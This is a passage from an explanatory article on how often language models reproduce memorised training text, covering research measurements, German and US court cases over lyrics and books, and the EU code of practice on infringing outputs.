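The score is also unstable when both rates are low. With rates of 0.002 and 0.004 it is 0.33, but if the first rate rises to 0.003, the score rises to 0.43. Because the score is a ratio, a model that copies in one output in a thousand under both kinds of prompt gets 0.5, the same as a model that copies in one output in three under both. The researchers therefore report both rates beside every score.

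### Why an empty prompt brings out so much

In three of the four pairs, prompts with no text reproduced about as much as training prefixes did, or more. Only OLMo 3's difference in near-verbatim recall was large enough to rule out chance (0.025 with no text and 0.009 with prefixes).

Most of this text was boilerplate. The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs for each model and kind of prompt, focusing on the longest matches. With no text in the prompt, about half of Comma's matching outputs were licences and code, and 72 of OLMo 3's were coding exercises or code. DFM Decoder mostly reproduced formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Danish newspapers.

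A marker that opens a document doesn't specify which document should follow, and text with many copies in the training data is both likely to follow and well memorised. The prefixes, by contrast, came from randomly chosen documents, most of which the model had not memorised. The model reproduced the true next 50 tokens of the prefix's document in 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of outputs, and most of the long copies came from other documents. A prefix test on random documents therefore gives an average for that kind of prompt, and other prompts can lead to more copying.

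Code explains most of OLMo 3's 41.4 per cent. After the researchers removed outputs that looked like code, the share fell to 8.7 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent with prefixes. Duplicated training text doesn't account for all the copying either. When the researchers counted only copies whose first 50 tokens occurred once in the training data, these still appeared in 6.6 per cent of outputs when Comma was given no text and 5.1 per cent when it was given prefixes.

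Few chatbot users will encounter this effect, because chatbots use the chat format. The study included no chat models, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying its results to such models without further tests. The natural sentences were not a sample of what people type. In particular, the researchers did not test prompts that name a document's title or author without quoting it, and left these for later work.

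### What further training did to the old text

DFM Decoder is Comma with further training on 30 billion tokens, 1.5 per cent of the original 2 trillion. It still copied long passages from Common Pile. With training prefixes as prompts, long copies made up 11.4 per cent of its outputs, compared with 13.6 per cent of Comma's. With one English word as the prompt, the shares were 6.5 and 10.9 per cent. With an empty prompt, they were 1.9 and 17.7 per cent, but this larger drop probably overstates how much memorised text the training removed, because DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish in that test.

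Most of the apparent loss was therefore a change in what the model tended to output, so by the definitions used earlier, the further training hid much more text than it removed. The training mixture still included Common Pile, which may have reinforced the model's memory of some of the old text, so training on entirely new data could have a larger effect.

### Ordinary requests to chatbots

An earlier study did test chatbots, although the researchers did not know what data the chatbots were trained on. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on 3,696 harmless writing tasks, such as a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for every stretch of at least 50 characters in the replies, allowing for wording that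 was already in the prompt.

The average share of text in matching stretches ranged from about 7 per cent for Gemini to just over 15 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27 per cent. Rates were similar in about 73,000 published conversations between real users and older chatbots.

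These percentages are not rates of memorisation. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, about a quarter to a third of the usual 50-token minimum, and some of the matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Two comparisons help to separate memory from habit:

- **People.** Aerni and colleagues compared the models with stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training. The median human text had no match at all. The human average for film reviews was over 7 per cent, but this was mostly plagiarism: of the 135 reviews with at least 80 per cent overlap, 122 were copies of older reviews.
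- **Recent events.** The models also wrote news articles about events from before and after their training cutoffs. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. That points to memorisation, but it also suggests that about half the overlap in news writing would have occurred anyway.

Long copies are better evidence, but they were rare. About 2.5 per cent of replies contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained a match of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a chatbot that answered a million such requests a day would still give about 100 replies containing a match of at least 1,000 characters.

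Telling the Llama models not to reproduce existing text lowered their average overlap from about 16 to about 6 per cent. Some replies still contained copies of 600 to 700 characters, so the instruction reduced stock phrasing more reliably than it prevented long copies.

The two studies indicate that ordinary prompts do bring out memorised text, but that long copies are uncommon and are mostly code, licences and reference material. Neither study was designed to measure what happens when a user asks for a protected work by name. A German court has decided a case about such requests.

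### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The official text of the judgment is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. The replies contained altered but clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics. The lawyers ran the requests without web search, so ChatGPT could not have copied the lyrics from a page it had just fetched.

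Some of the chats used GPT-4. For those with GPT-4o, the lawyers had set up custom assistants whose instructions described them as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. This is a mild form of "correct answer" framing. When the court described the prompts as very simple, it listed only the questions. The instructions could not have supplied the lyrics, so they don't weaken the evidence of memorisation, but they make the GPT-4o chats less representative of what an ordinary user would see.

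OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show that a user can do this, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions with one-word answers, which the chatbot had to join into a sentence. The result combined lines from two of the songs. The court found that this supported GEMA's case, because the riddle was so unlike GEMA's questions. The riddle specified each of the 13 words, whereas a song title specifies almost none of the lyrics.

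OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on the lyrics. The court therefore compared the outputs with the originals directly, and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. This inference is reasonable for long passages, though the court did not rely on a matched control. GEMA could have strengthened its evidence by asking the chatbot for the lyrics of songs released after the models were trained and showing that it invented the words.

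The court went on to hold that the memorised lyrics were copies within the models themselves. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to people, directly or with technical aids. The judges gave three main reasons:

1. The law covers copying in any form, so it doesn't matter that the model holds the lyrics as parameters that yield probabilities. An MP3 file also discards much of the original recording and still counts as a copy.
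2. Nobody has to point to a separate block of data for each song. The information in some image files is scattered too.
3. It is enough that someone can bring the lyrics out. Difficulty in doing so would not change the result.

By this reasoning, a model's propensity to reproduce a text is irrelevant to whether it contains a copy. The court treated the simple prompts as proof of memorisation, not a condition for it. An exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, because it covers copies made while preparing the training data, not copies that remain in the model.

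Propensity matters more in deciding who is responsible for the output. According to the judgment's editorial headnotes, the operator is normally liable, but control can pass to a user who provokes the output. Simple questions do not shift control to the user.

OpenAI has appealed. It argues that models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that users could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026). A law firm's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

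The same regional court has since ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Its judgment of 31 July, LG München I (2026), prohibits Suno from copying five musical works and the chorus of a sixth without GEMA's consent. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm* reports that the court accepted evidence of outputs that closely matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm. Suno disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal.

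### American cases

US courts have mostly considered whether training on protected works is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The evidence that models reproduce these works has varied widely between cases.

In **Bartz v. Anthropic**, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude, but did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. In his order of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the books, and still held that the training was fair use. He noted that the authors would have had a different case if users had seen infringing outputs. He did not extend fair use to the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. The parties then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which he preliminarily approved in September 2025.

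**Kadrey v. Meta.** Two days after the *Bartz* order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on a claim by 13 authors against Meta. According to the evidence, Llama would produce no more than 50 words of any of their books, even with prompts designed to bring out memorised text. He ruled for Meta on training, chiefly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and stressed that the decision covered only those authors. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

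The finding about 50 words is compatible with considerable memorisation. One of the 13 authors was Ta-Nehisi Coates, and by Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly a third of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. That share includes passages the model was far too unlikely to produce for a user to extract them.

***The New York Times* v. Microsoft and OpenAI.** The newspaper's evidence was about a hundred GPT-4 continuations like the one described earlier. OpenAI blamed them on manipulated prompts or selective reporting. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed, including the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users. He was ruling on whether the allegations were plausible and did not decide whether the examples were representative.

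The case may eventually produce much better evidence of propensity. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. If the conversations are a random sample and a search finds no copy of a particular article, the rate of copying for that article is probably below one in 6 million conversations. The search would measure what users received in that period, after any filters, but could not show what the model had memorised.

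In **Concord v. Anthropic**, filed in October 2023, music publishers sued over song lyrics. Their examples included direct requests for lyrics and a request for a new song about the death of Buddy Holly. Claude answered the request for a new song with words from Don McLean's "American Pie". That request is closer to a test of propensity, because the user had not asked for an existing song. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that Anthropic would keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics.

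Two months later she dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because the publishers had not adequately alleged that anyone besides their own representatives had obtained the lyrics. She let them amend the complaint and in October 2025 allowed the revised claims to proceed. A company can thus have a good defence to a claim about its users even if the plaintiffs' own prompts reliably produce copies.

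### What each argument can establish

Companies are right that contrived prompts are weak evidence of what ordinary users receive. A plaintiff who reports only successful attempts has not measured how often the model reproduces protected text, and ordinary users may never do anything like a procedure that needs hundreds of requests or a fine-tuned model. A plaintiff who claims that users receive protected text needs conversation logs, or tests using realistic requests chosen before the results were known.

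The objection that a prompt was unusual doesn't rebut a claim that the model has stored the text. If a long passage was not in the prompt and ordinary predictability cannot explain it, it must have come from the weights. OpenAI's reply that its models learn statistical patterns is compatible with this, because a pattern can be specific enough to reproduce one particular song.

Measuring a model cannot settle whether text encoded in this way is a copy, or whether making it was lawful, because these are legal questions. The Munich court held that it was an unlawful copy. Judge Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that the models held copies, but found the training lawful under a different legal test.

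### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Its copyright chapter contains two commitments on infringing outputs.

First, providers commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Second, they commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms of service. Providers that release models under free and open-source licences can instead warn users in the documentation. Both commitments apply whether the provider builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

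The code doesn't specify a test, a minimum length for a copy or an acceptable rate of copying. Its wording concerns outputs, so a provider could try to satisfy it with filters and refusals while leaving memorised text in the weights. That would not address the Munich court's objection to copies within the model.

To find out whether its safeguards work, a provider would need to test both ordinary requests, including requests for works by name, and lead-ins chosen to defeat the safeguards. A propensity score cannot replace either test. Barmina and colleagues state that their scores do not correspond to any legal threshold, and that a low score does not show that any particular document or rights holder is safe.
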